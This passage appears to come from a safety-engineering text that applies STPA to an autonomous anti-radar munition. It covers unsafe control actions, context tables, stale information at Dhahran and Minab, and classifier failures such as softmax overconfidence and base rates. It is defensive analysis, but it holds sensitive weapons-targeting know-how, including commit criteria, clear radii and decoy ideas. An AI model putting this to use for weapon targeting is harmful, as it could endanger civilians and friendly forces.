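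| Update target list | UCA-13: The operator does not update the list when friendly troops have captured a radar of a listed type [H-1] | UCA-14: The operator sends a list that omits a friendly radar in the area [H-1] | UCA-15: The operator sends the update too late, less than 5 seconds before impact on a captured radar [H-1] | UCA-16: The operator stops sending before the whole list has arrived [H-1] |

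UCA-5 follows from the munition's figures. The munition takes 20 seconds to reach its target after committing, so if it commits 10 seconds before its two-hour authorisation expires, it will strike 10 seconds after the expiry. The software's clock check would have passed, because the authorisation was still valid at the moment of commit.

Aborting is usually the safe option for this munition, but it can be hazardous when the warhead is armed and the fuel is almost gone. A munition that breaks off its dive in that state will still come down somewhere, and its warhead may be live when someone finds it. UCA-7 matters because engineers tend to treat an abort as safe whenever anything is in doubt, and so could overlook this case.

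The last cell of the table applies because sending a long list over a weak data link takes time, and the friendly positions may be at the end of the list. The analysts might well have missed this and marked the cell "not applicable", since updating a list looks like a single command. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas advise a second look at every cell marked this way. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* instead has analysts find a circumstance for each of the four types. The handbook's rule is better, because a type can have several entries or none, and an analyst who must fill every cell will start inventing entries.

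Another team would probably fill in the table differently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards, and argues that STPA's merit is that others can audit their judgements. The analysts should therefore also record why they left a cell empty.

### Thomas's context tables

Analysts who fill in such a table from memory and experience can forget things, so Thomas proposed a more systematic procedure. The analysts pick the facts that determine whether a command is dangerous, list the possible values of each fact, and write out every combination as a row. For each row, they judge whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. They also record whether giving it too early or too late would be hazardous.

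His simplest example is a controller for train doors. Whether withholding the "open" command is hazardous depends on four facts: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform and whether someone is caught in the doorway. Each fact has two values, so the table has 16 rows. Withholding the command is never hazardous when the train is moving, so eight of the rows collapse into one. Another four collapse into one because withholding the command is always hazardous when the train has stopped in an emergency, which leaves six rows.

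Behind the table is a formal definition. Thomas writes a hazardous control action as four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller.
- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is a control action that this controller can give.
- Co is the context, a set of conditions such as "train motion = stopped", with no fact appearing twice.

The combination counts as hazardous only if it can cause at least one of the listed hazards. This definition has no type for timing, so the analysts include timing in the context or write it as a separate time limit.

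A computer can generate all the combinations from the control structure and the list of facts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) also brings language models into the process. But Thomas leaves it to engineers to remove the harmless combinations. Engineers also have to choose the facts, and no procedure can generate a combination that includes a fact nobody thought of.

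Three facts are enough to illustrate this for the munition's commit command. The analysts judge these facts at the moment of impact, because that is when the munition applies force. "Authorised" means that the commander's authorisation still covers the place and time.

| | Enemy military radar? | Authorised? | Protected person within 100 metres? | Example | Commit leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
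| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | A radar alone in a field | No hazard |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A radar with a farmer walking past | H-2 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | A radar that has driven out of the area | H-1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | A radar that has driven out of the area and into a village | H-1, H-2 |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | A captured radar with a friendly crew | H-1 |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | A civil weather radar with technicians at work | H-1, H-2 |
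| 7 | No | No | No | A captured radar after the two hours are over | H-1 |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | A weather radar and its technicians after the two hours are over | H-1, H-2 |

Commit is safe in one of the eight contexts. The first column needs the word "enemy". If the analysts had written only "military radar", the captured radar in context 5 would have fallen under context 1, and they would have marked it safe to attack. The table leaves out friendly aircraft near the flight path (H-4), which would need a separate column.

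Thomas turns such tables into requirements with two functions. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if providing the command in that context leads to hazard H, and HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if not providing it does. A third function, R(SC, CA, Co), is true if the specification requires the controller to give the command. It has to satisfy two conditions for every hazard and context:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)
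- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

The specification must not require a command in contexts where giving it is hazardous, and must require it in contexts where withholding it is hazardous. If giving and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context, no specification can satisfy the two conditions, and the design has a conflict.

Thomas found such conflicts when he studied the valve that shuts off the steam line in a generalised version of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. Closing the valve contains a leak but removes a source of cooling. In seven of the 16 contexts in his table, it was hazardous both to close the valve and to leave it open. In all seven, something had leaked or ruptured and the backup cooling was inadequate. After he consulted nuclear engineers and regulators, it appeared that earlier safety analyses of the valve might not have covered these cases. Existing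 controllers did not account for the state of the backup cooling and could close the valve automatically after any rupture.

The munition has a conflict in context 2 if a farmer is walking past an authorised radar while friendly pilots are within range of the radar's missiles. Committing leads to H-2, and holding fire leads to H-6. Ranking the losses would settle which hazard to accept. Thomas prefers to change the design so that nobody has to choose. Here, the army could keep its pilots out of range until the munition has destroyed the radar.

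### What "not given" and "too late" mean exactly

Software engineers can also check a model of the software against the context table automatically. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) translates each type of unsafe control action into a formula for this check. In the formulas below, time runs in steps, c means that the context holds, a means that the software is sending the command, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". In the first row, c is a context in which the command is dangerous, and in the other rows it is a context in which the command is needed.

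| Type to prevent | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Given | G(c → ¬a) | Never send the command while the context holds |
| Too early | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) | Do not send it in the step just before the context begins |
| Too late | (c → a) ∧ G(¬c → X(c → a)) | Send it in the first step in which the context holds |
| Applied too long | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) | Stop sending it once the context has ended |
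| Stopped too soon | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) | Keep sending it until the context ends |

Some of this precision matters for a weapon. An earlier formula for "too late", by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, required the software to send the command at every step while the context held. A munition that committed once, on time, would have broken the rule one step later because it did not commit again.

"Not given" is ambiguous. A rule against it could require the software to send the command at every step while the context holds, or at least once before the context ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second reading because the first also rules out late and interrupted commands, which have their own formulas. But the second reading alone is too weak for an abort. Suppose an abort works only up to 15 seconds after commit, and a child comes within 100 metres of the target at 5 seconds and is due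 to leave at 17. An abort at 16 seconds would satisfy the rule but come too late to work, so the analysts also need the "too late" entry.

The "too early" formula applies only to the last step before the context begins, so a munition that commits two steps before its authorisation starts would not violate it. The formula for "given" covers this case, provided the analysts have listed committing without authorisation as unsafe.

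All these formulas refer to values inside the software, so checking them has the same limit as a conformance test. The software passes even when the camera has missed a person.

### Comparing what the software believes with what is true

Thomas takes the columns of the context tables from the controller's process model, which *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes as a model of the "assumed state" of the process. An analyst can therefore read "protected person: no" to mean either that no protected person is present or that the software has not recorded one. Leveson and Thomas require the first reading, even though the software can act only on what it has recorded.

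Writing both readings side by side shows which actions are conforming but unsafe. Published STPA does not include this step, but it follows from two STPA rules, that the context describes what is true and that the controller acts on what it believes.

As before, *b* is the software's belief, *w* is the true state, and *S(b)* is the action the specification prescribes for that belief. An action conforms if it equals *S(b)*, and it is unsafe if taking it in *w* leads to a hazard.

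With three yes-or-no facts, there are eight possible beliefs and eight possible true contexts. Under the specification, the software commits only when it believes it is in context 1 (an enemy radar, authorised, with nobody nearby). But the true context could be any of the eight, and a commit is hazardous in the other seven. For each of those seven, the analysts need a loss scenario that explains how the software could mistake it for context 1.

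The software is wrong about one fact in three of these cases (contexts 2, 3 and 5), about two facts in another three, and about all three in context 8. Analysts can start with the single errors, but they should not assume that the others are far-fetched. Losing track of the munition's position can make the software wrong about two facts at once, because the munition may be both outside the authorised area and above a village.

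Seven is the number of cases to examine and does not measure how likely they are. With *n* yes-or-no facts and one context in which commit is safe, the count is always 2ⁿ − 1. Splitting "enemy military radar" into "military radar" and "belongs to the enemy" would raise the count from 7 to 15 without changing how dangerous the munition is.

The count also doesn't fall if the software can record a fact as "unknown" and must then hold fire. There are now 27 possible beliefs, and the one that permits firing occurs less often, but when it does occur, any of the same seven contexts can still be true.

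Holding fire can also conform to the specification and be unsafe. The specification prescribes it for the other seven beliefs. If the object is actually an authorised enemy radar and friendly aircraft are within range of its missiles, holding fire leads to H-6 whether or not anyone is nearby (contexts 1 and 2). The seven beliefs and two contexts give another 14 combinations of belief and truth. In one of these, the software is right about everything, including the presence of both the radar and the farmer. This is the conflict in context 2, and better sensors cannot resolve it. Apart from such conflicts, a specification that meets Thomas's two conditions prescribes an unsafe action only when a belief is false.

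The published work closest to this comparison is Thomas's table of "process model flaws", which he derives from the context tables. For the doors opening away from a platform, for example, it lists the false belief that the train is at one. He points out that the reverse mistake may be harmless, so engineers can design the platform sensor to indicate "not at a platform" when it fails. The table also shows how easily an analyst can confuse what is true with what the controller believes. As a cause of the doors opening on a moving train, it lists the false belief that the train is moving, when the dangerous belief is that the train has stopped.

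*The missing link* (2021), a paper on automated driving, describes a similar idea, the "hazardous misperception pattern", which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause dangerous behaviour in it. The eight contexts don't include such sequences, which matter because a car may cope with missing a pedestrian in one camera frame but not in twenty.

The analysts do not need to know which context will be true on the day to make the comparison; they only need to list the contexts that could be. *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes the "ground truth" model of a component from the known one, and notes that the first is not usually available in advance. However, the comparison cannot reveal facts that the analysts have left out. If nobody has thought of captured radars, no row will include a friendly crew, and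 the comparison will not reveal that possibility.

### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake here is to write the context as a belief. Leveson and Thomas reject the wording "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" for an automatic brake. The munition's equivalent would be "The software commits when it wrongly believes that nobody is within 100 metres", which leaves out a commit that a programming error triggers even though the software has detected the person. A worse version is "The software commits when it has detected a person within 100 metres", which, like the belief-based hazard, leaves out everyone the camera missed.

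Analysts also write causes as contexts, as in "The software commits when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation". Jamming does no harm if the munition is still where it should be, and a munition can leave its area for other reasons, such as a wrong map. The context should be that the target is outside the authorised area. Jamming then becomes one of the possible causes to look for in the next step. The context may still mention the controller. "When the warhead is armed" is a fact about the munition, and in UCA-7 it is part of what makes the abort dangerous.

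The analysis of a weapon needs the "not given" column, even though a weapon that does nothing looks safe. Without this column, the analysis of the commit command would miss the danger to friendly pilots in UCA-1 and, on a ship, the failure to shoot down an incoming missile. The analysis of the abort command would miss UCA-6, in which the software correctly commits to a radar in an empty field but does not abort when someone walks into view.

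## Tracing unsafe actions to outdated information

Engineers need to know how an unsafe control action could happen before they can prevent it. In UCA-4, for instance, the software commits when a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact. The camera may have missed someone behind a wall, someone may have arrived after the last image, or a programmer may have got the distance check wrong. A better camera might find the person behind the wall but would not fix the distance check.

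In the fourth step of STPA, analysts write loss scenarios to explain how unsafe control actions could occur. Outdated information is a good place to start because, even when every sensor works, the software can act on a model of the situation that was accurate when it was formed but no longer is.

### Building a loss scenario

The analysts start from one unsafe control action and check whether each part of the control loop could have produced it. Pereira and colleagues group the possible flaws into wrong commands from the controller, faulty execution of commands, and missing or inadequate feedback. They look for these flaws at every level, from the hardware up to management. They also examine the circumstances in which people make decisions.

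Leveson and Thomas give an example of missing feedback. The rudder pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although real aircraft with the same pedals had no such trouble. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Leveson and Thomas also describe a command that did not take effect. When an aircraft battery malfunctioned in 2013, a control system should have moved valves to clear the smoke, but the malfunction had also cut the power to that system.

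For the munition, a first pass round the loop might produce these entries:

| Part of the loop | What the analysts look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | A rule that gives the wrong command even when the belief is true | The software measures the 100 metres from the munition's own position instead of the point of impact |
| Process model | A false belief | The software still has a road down as empty after a family has turned into it |
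| Feedback | Data that are missing, late or wrong | Smoke hides the target from the camera |
| Other controllers | An unsafe command or input from elsewhere | The operator loads yesterday's list of friendly positions |
| Command path and aircraft | A correct command that does not take effect | The software orders an abort and the control surfaces jam |

These entries are causes, and a scenario has to connect the cause to the hazard. Here is one for UCA-4:

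*Eight seconds before commit, the camera shows nobody within 100 metres of an enemy radar. A farmer is 135 metres away and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The specification tells the software to check only the 100 metres, so it commits. Images taken 2 and 12 seconds after commit show the farmer at 120 and 105 metres, so the software does not abort. When the munition strikes, he is 93 metres away [H-2].*

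In this scenario no component fails, every image is accurate, and the software follows its specification. The farmer crosses the 100-metre line 15.3 seconds after commit, but an abort works only in the first 15 seconds. Software that waits for someone to cross the line before aborting therefore cannot protect him, and a better camera would not change this.

Because the analysts have written out the full sequence of events, the designers can see several possible fixes. They could make the software check a wider circle, take another image later in the dive, or shorten the dive. If the worksheet listed only "camera delay", they would probably order a faster camera.

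### How old the information is at impact

Information age is the time between observing a fact and when an action based on it takes effect. The munition's action takes effect at impact, 20 seconds after commit. A developer who promises that the software never commits on an image more than 10 seconds old is therefore promising an information age of at most 30 seconds.

The analysts can convert this age into a distance. If *d* is the minimum distance at impact, *v* is the highest speed at which someone might approach, and *a* is the information age, then the radius *r* that had to be clear when the camera took the image is:

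*r* = *d* + *v* × *a*

In 30 seconds, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres, and a vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) covers 450 metres. To keep both at least 100 metres from the impact, the software needed an image with no one on foot within 145 metres and no vehicles within 550 metres. The draft rule sets the distance at 100 metres in both cases.

| Time of the last image the software can act on | Information age | Clear radius, walkers | Clear radius, vehicles |
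|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds before commit | 30 s | 145 m | 550 m |
| At commit | 20 s | 130 m | 400 m |
| 5 seconds after commit | 15 s | 122.5 m | 325 m |
| 15 seconds after commit, the last moment for an abort | 5 s | 107.5 m | 175 m |

The simplest fix is to make the software check the full 550-metre radius before it commits. That circle covers about 0.95 square kilometres, and near a main road it would seldom be free of vehicles. The munition would then hold fire most of the time, which leads to H-6 if friendly pilots are within range of the radar's missiles.

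A fresh image at the last moment for an abort reduces the radius for vehicles to 175 metres and the area to about a tenth of its previous size. The software can then commit in more places and abort if someone comes too close. It must also apply the formula to every later image. In the farmer's case, the image taken 12 seconds after commit was 8 seconds old at impact, so nobody on foot should have been within 112 metres. The farmer was at 105 metres, so the software should have aborted.

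The munition's present design does not guarantee an image at that moment. With 10 seconds between observations, the last usable one may come only 5 seconds after commit, so the table includes a row for it. If the software needs 2 seconds to analyse an image, the camera has to take it 7 seconds before impact, and the radii grow to 110.5 and 205 metres. The designers also have to check that the camera can see the whole circle during the dive, and that a late abort does not leave the munition with too little fuel to return, so that it comes down with a live warhead (UCA-7).

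A delay on the data link also adds to the age of the information. A camera image that the operator sees 2 seconds late is 2 seconds older than it looks. An operator who wants to stop the attack also needs time to react and send the abort.

Analysts should record two limits of the formula. The result depends on the chosen speeds, and a motorcycle at 25 metres per second would require a radius of 225 metres even with the most recent image. The formula also assumes that anyone who approaches the target must first cross the edge of the circle. A person who steps out of a house next to the radar was already inside the circle, and enlarging it would not help if the camera cannot see indoors.

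For some facts, the calculation gives a distance that no safety margin can cover. The munition from the earlier example commits at 9:15 and strikes 20 seconds later, using a list of friendly positions from 6:00. By the time it strikes, the list is 11,720 seconds old, and a soldier could have walked 17.6 kilometres or a vehicle driven 176. The munition's safety therefore depends on somebody reporting the movement and on the report reaching the software. A list of radar antenna shapes, by contrast, could be years old and do no harm. The analysts should therefore set the permitted age separately for each belief, according to how fast the fact can change.

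### When no news counts as no change

Forty minutes into the mission, the commander learns that allied troops are entering the area and withdraws the authorisation. The operator passes this on at once, but the enemy is jamming the data link. The software keeps the last message it received, and nothing on board indicates that its record of the authorisation is out of date. Half an hour later, the software commits to a radar, and the munition strikes without authorisation (UCA-3).

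A munition may receive no update because a message was lost or because nobody noticed or reported a change. The analysts need a separate scenario for each cause, since the two require different fixes. If the munition had to acknowledge every message, the operator would know that the withdrawal had not arrived. But acknowledgements would not help if a friendly unit captured a radar and forgot to tell headquarters.

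Sometimes an update arrives but contains nothing new. For example, the camera's software might freeze and send the same image every 10 seconds. If the munition timestamps each image on receipt, a check that rejects old images will accept every copy. This can't happen if the camera timestamps the image when it takes it and the copies keep the original timestamp.

A related problem arises when a permission stays valid until someone cancels it, because safety then depends on someone noticing the reason to cancel, sending the message and getting it through. An expiry time limits the damage, but some targets will be missed as a result. The munition's authorisation expires after two hours, so it can act on a withdrawn authorisation for at most that long, unless the operator has extended the mission. The list of friendly positions has no expiry time.

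### The missile defence assessment

The US Missile Defense Agency found a similar weakness, at least in its published example. The agency was combining radars, command centres and interceptors, many of them developed by separate programmes, into a single Ballistic Missile Defense System, and wanted to know how much safety risk remained. Its assessors started when major design changes were already difficult, and had to work from existing documents that might be ambiguous, incomplete or out of date.

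Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with the Fictional Missile Interceptor System, which resembles the agency's real programmes. An early warning system reports a missile, and the fire control software commands a radar to track it. Once the data are good enough, the operators order an engagement. The fire control software sends launch orders to a launch station, which prepares the interceptor's flight computer and controls the launch sequence. The flight computer then ignites the rocket motor.

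The hazard is that the system "inadvertently launches an interceptor missile". This wording has the same weakness as "accidental launch", but the analysis was only about how the system could launch when nobody meant it to.

The assessors made a worksheet for every command, with blanks for each way it could be unsafe. They also looked for commands that were missing between two components. The "fire enable" command allows the launch station to fire live interceptors. Until the station receives this command, it answers any launch order with an error and discards the order.

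| "Fire enable" is | Effect on the hazard of inadvertent launch |
|---|---|
| Missing | None, because no launch can take place |
| Given incorrectly | The station starts to accept launch orders, which could end in a launch if another command is also wrong or mistimed |
| Too early | The station is open to a mistaken launch order for longer than necessary |
| Too late | None, because the launch is only delayed |
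| Out of order with "fire disable" | The station could remain able to launch when nobody intends it |
| Stopped too soon | Not applicable, because it is a single command |

The assessors waited until a second pass to ask whether the design allowed any of this to happen. They then searched requirements, designs and test records for ways each unsafe command could arise, and found two for "fire enable given incorrectly".

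The fire control computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters the command "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. A track is the system's running record of an object that its sensors are following. The condition seems like a sensible safeguard, since there should be no active track when no missile is in the air, but the specification did not make clear what counts as active. The assessors learned from interviews with the developers that operators choose the criteria. The software can declare a track inactive after a certain time without radar input, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception.

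An operator can deselect all three options, a case that apparently nobody had thought through. Every track then stays active permanently, even that of a missile that came down long ago. If someone now enters "weapons free" by mistake, the safeguard still works as written but no longer stops the computer from immediately sending "fire enable" when there is nothing to shoot at.

The other finding concerns tests, which crews regularly run with a simulator that mimics the interceptor's flight computer. An earlier hazard analysis had recognised that test commands could reach real interceptors, so the designers made the launch station report whether it was connected only to simulators or to any live interceptor. If the fire control computer detects a change, it warns the operator and offers to switch to the matching state. However, the report takes a moment to arrive, so this feedback can also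 be outdated. If someone connects a live interceptor and the fire control software sends a test "fire enable" before the updated report arrives, the command goes to a live launch station.

No component failed in either case, and each worked as its designers intended, so an FMEA could easily have missed both problems. A reader of the specification alone could also have missed the expired track, because the developers knew the relevant fact but had not written it there. The worksheet gave the assessors a reason to ask about it. For the munition, this suggests that the analysts should interview whoever wrote the code that deletes old data and look at every setting the operator can switch off.

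The example is limited as evidence because the system is fictional and the paper does not disclose what the agency found in its real one. Neither finding leads to a launch by itself, because the station would still need a launch order. Pereira and colleagues also count it as an advantage that an assessment is complete once the assessors have examined every control action. Assessors can finish the list of commands because it is finite, but the search for causes has no natural end, as the deselected options show.

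### A clock error at Dhahran

Software that rejects old data needs a reliable clock. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery meant to stop such missiles did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

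After the Patriot's radar first detected an object, the software used the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where a Scud would appear next. It searched only a small window around that position, called the "range gate". If the object appeared there, the software tracked it as a missile; otherwise it discarded the detection as false.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, but the computer kept only 24 bits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every count. This error is harmless over an hour, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, and the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds.

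| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

According to the auditors, the Patriot would lose its target after running for about 20 hours. At 100 hours, it searched more than half a kilometre away from the Scud and found nothing.

The analysts classify this as an action not given, because the battery did not launch while a missile was on its way in. That matches H-5, in which a defensive weapon leaves an incoming attack unopposed, rather than H-6, in which a munition leaves an enemy radar working. The radar data were fresh, but the software combined them with a wrong time and so miscalculated where the missile should be. A test lasting an hour or two would not have revealed the problem.

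The designers had expected crews to move the Patriot often and run it for only a few hours at a time, which would have kept the error small. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in place and ran for days. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had learned from Israeli data that the range gate shifted after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, and they sent a warning about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, a restart would have set the clock back to zero, but the crew had no reason to think that restarting mattered.

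The munition's clock could be slow or fast. If it is 10 seconds slow by the end of the mission, the munition may strike up to 10 seconds after the authorisation ends [H-1]. If the clock is a minute behind the one at the operator's station, a minute-old message looks new. A fast clock makes fresh messages look old, so the software may hold fire when friendly pilots need it to attack [H-6]. Images are less of a problem as long as the same clock stamps the image and later measures its age, because a constant error cancels out.

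### The school at Minab

Information in a database can be years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the United States' war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites counts of 156 deaths from Amnesty International and at least 182 from Iranian state media.

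People put the site on a target list and approved the strike, and the Tomahawk cruise missiles, which were not autonomous weapons, went where their users had sent them. The case is relevant because an autonomous weapon that carries a database of fixed targets would depend on the same kind of record those people used, with nobody to question it in the final minutes before a strike.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what follows comes from journalists and anonymous officials. Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the strike by early March. President Trump blamed Iran at first, but analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the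 administration had still not directly accepted blame. An official told Egypt Independent that US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had received the investigators' findings in April and wanted to examine the failures further because some went back years. In October, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, while The Straits Times' sources said officials wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. As of 22 November, officials had still not explained the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

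The accounts agree on the main point, that the target data were out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images show the two as a single site in 2013 and a fence between them by 2016. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, adds that images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and children's playground markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the place as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Staff looked at the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

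The New York Times reported that the targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown it, since the playground was visible a year earlier. The images may have been older than reported, or the staff may have failed to recognise what was in them. The first would be a loss scenario about outdated information and the second one about wrong classification, and the published accounts do not establish which is right.

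On a control diagram, the analyst's note is feedback with no path to the people who needed it. The military had the correct information for almost seven years but stored it in a system that did not supply the target list. Newer satellites would not have solved this problem, and neither would a time stamp on the database entry if each review had renewed the date without anyone checking the site.

Investigators and the manufacturer disagree about the role of artificial intelligence. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs to help staff with tasks such as targeting. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Bloomberg's sources say that some staff relied on Maven too much, expecting it to catch outdated or contradictory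 intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be true. If the staff thought Maven was checking the age of the data and Palantir thought the staff were doing so, nobody was checking it, and the error could have occurred without a software malfunction. Zee News likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

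The pace of the campaign left little time for people to find the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams, which the Pentagon had reduced, reviewed the site. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated images was common, but an image is only the start of checking a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions the law of war requires. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the White House rejected that finding.

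A more serious dispute concerns what the commanders knew. SAN reports that, according to CNN's sources, the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If it is true, analysts of a similar system would need a scenario in which the software detects the outdated record and warns the right person, but the strike goes ahead because that person is allowed to dismiss the warning.

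## Tracing unsafe actions to wrong classification

In UCA-2, the munition commits when the object is not an enemy military radar. This can happen because the software has put the object in the wrong class, even if the munition's last image is one second old and its receiver and clock are working correctly. Classification is the step that turns sensor readings into a label such as "listed military radar". The label can be false even when the software works as specified, and the analysts need a loss scenario for each way this can happen.

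### The target profile is a proxy

Whether a radar is a lawful target depends on who uses it and for what purpose, and no sensor on the munition measures either. The army therefore gives the software a target profile, which consists of a signal from a listed type of radar and a military-looking vehicle at the same position. The profile is a proxy, meaning something measurable that usually goes with the thing that matters. It can stop doing so in several ways:

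| Feature in the profile | What the army takes it to mean | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from a listed type of radar | The enemy is operating the radar | Friendly troops have captured one, or a civil airport has bought one |
| Large truck with a raised antenna | The vehicle is military | A television crew is broadcasting next to a radar |
| Steady signal from one place | The radar is guiding missiles | The enemy has set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy |

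A better classifier does not fix this, because a munition that recognised the listed radars perfectly would attack every captured one in its area, while a poor classifier would miss a few. For each feature in the profile, the analysts should ask who else could produce it. They should also ask how the enemy could fake it, since a decoy beside a farmhouse costs much less than a radar.

### Objects that belong to no class

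Many classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes. The software calculates a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula for the conversion is called softmax, where *zᵢ* is the raw score for class *i* and *pᵢ* is its share:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + … + exp(*zₙ*))

Suppose the classifier for the munition's camera knows only radar trucks, ordinary trucks and buses. It sees a radar truck, which matches the first class well, and then a combine harvester, which matches nothing:

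| Class | Raw score for the radar truck | Raw score for the harvester | Percentage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar truck | 4 | −6 | 93.6% |
| Ordinary truck | 1 | −9 | 4.7% |
| Bus | 0 | −10 | 1.7% |

The percentages are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. "93.6% radar truck" means that the object looks far more like a radar truck than like an ordinary truck or a bus, though it may not look much like a radar truck.

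The developer could add a class for "anything else", but would have to train it on examples, and nobody can collect examples of objects they haven't thought of. Rejecting objects with low raw scores would work for this harvester but not for every unfamiliar object, because a classifier can also give a high raw score to an object unlike any in its training data.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

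*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers often split their data at random, training the classifier on one part and testing it on the other. Both parts then come from the same flights. If all the flights took place over dry ground in summer, a good test result shows only that the classifier works in those conditions.

Colijn and Podar point out that accuracy falls when the world changes and nobody retrains the model. For instance, a long war changes the places where the weapon operates, and an army may issue new uniforms. They argue from general experience with machine learning and do not measure the loss of accuracy in any weapon.

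The classifier's confidence score may not fall along with its accuracy. A score is well calibrated if the classifier is right about 95% of the objects to which it gives 95%. The developer can check this only on the data available, so the munition's rule "commit only above 95%" has a known meaning only in similar conditions. A scenario for UCA-2 might read:

*In January, snow hides the outline of a telephone company's repair truck. The classifier has never seen snow and gives "radar truck" 97%. A listed radar is transmitting from a wood 80 metres behind the truck, and the receiver cannot separate two positions so close together. The specification permits a commit above 95%, so the software commits, and the munition strikes the repair truck [H-1].*

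Raising the threshold to 99% might save this truck but not others, because the score doesn't measure how unfamiliar the scene is. The army could instead forbid using the munition over snow until the developer has tested it there. Engineers can also try to detect and correct such errors during flight, but that is a matter for the safety constraints.

### Ten radars among a thousand vehicles

A classifier can perform as well in the field as in the test and still be wrong about most of the objects it nominates as targets. Suppose the munition searches an area with 10 enemy radars and 1,000 other vehicles. The classifier recognises 95% of the radars and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for radars. On average it nominates 9.5 radars and 20 other vehicles, so only 32% of the objects it nominates are radars.

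If there are *n* radars and *m* other vehicles, and the detection and false alarm rates are *d* and *f*, the share of correct nominations is:

*nd* / (*nd* + *mf*)

The table keeps the classifier and the 1,000 other vehicles the same and changes only the number of radars:

| Radars in the area | True nominations | False nominations | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 20 | 98% |
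| 100 | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of radars and other vehicles can truthfully report that 98% of the nominations were right. The developer can also claim 98% accuracy for the area with 10 radars, because the classifier labels about 990 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly. Neither figure measures how often the munition will dive on a radar rather than another vehicle, which is what the commander needs to know.

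The last row is the most dangerous. After the first strike, the enemy may drive the remaining radars away. If that happens, the classifier will still nominate about 20 vehicles, all wrongly, with the same confidence as before. The commander's knowledge of whether any radars remain has a separate information age, which improving the camera will not reduce.

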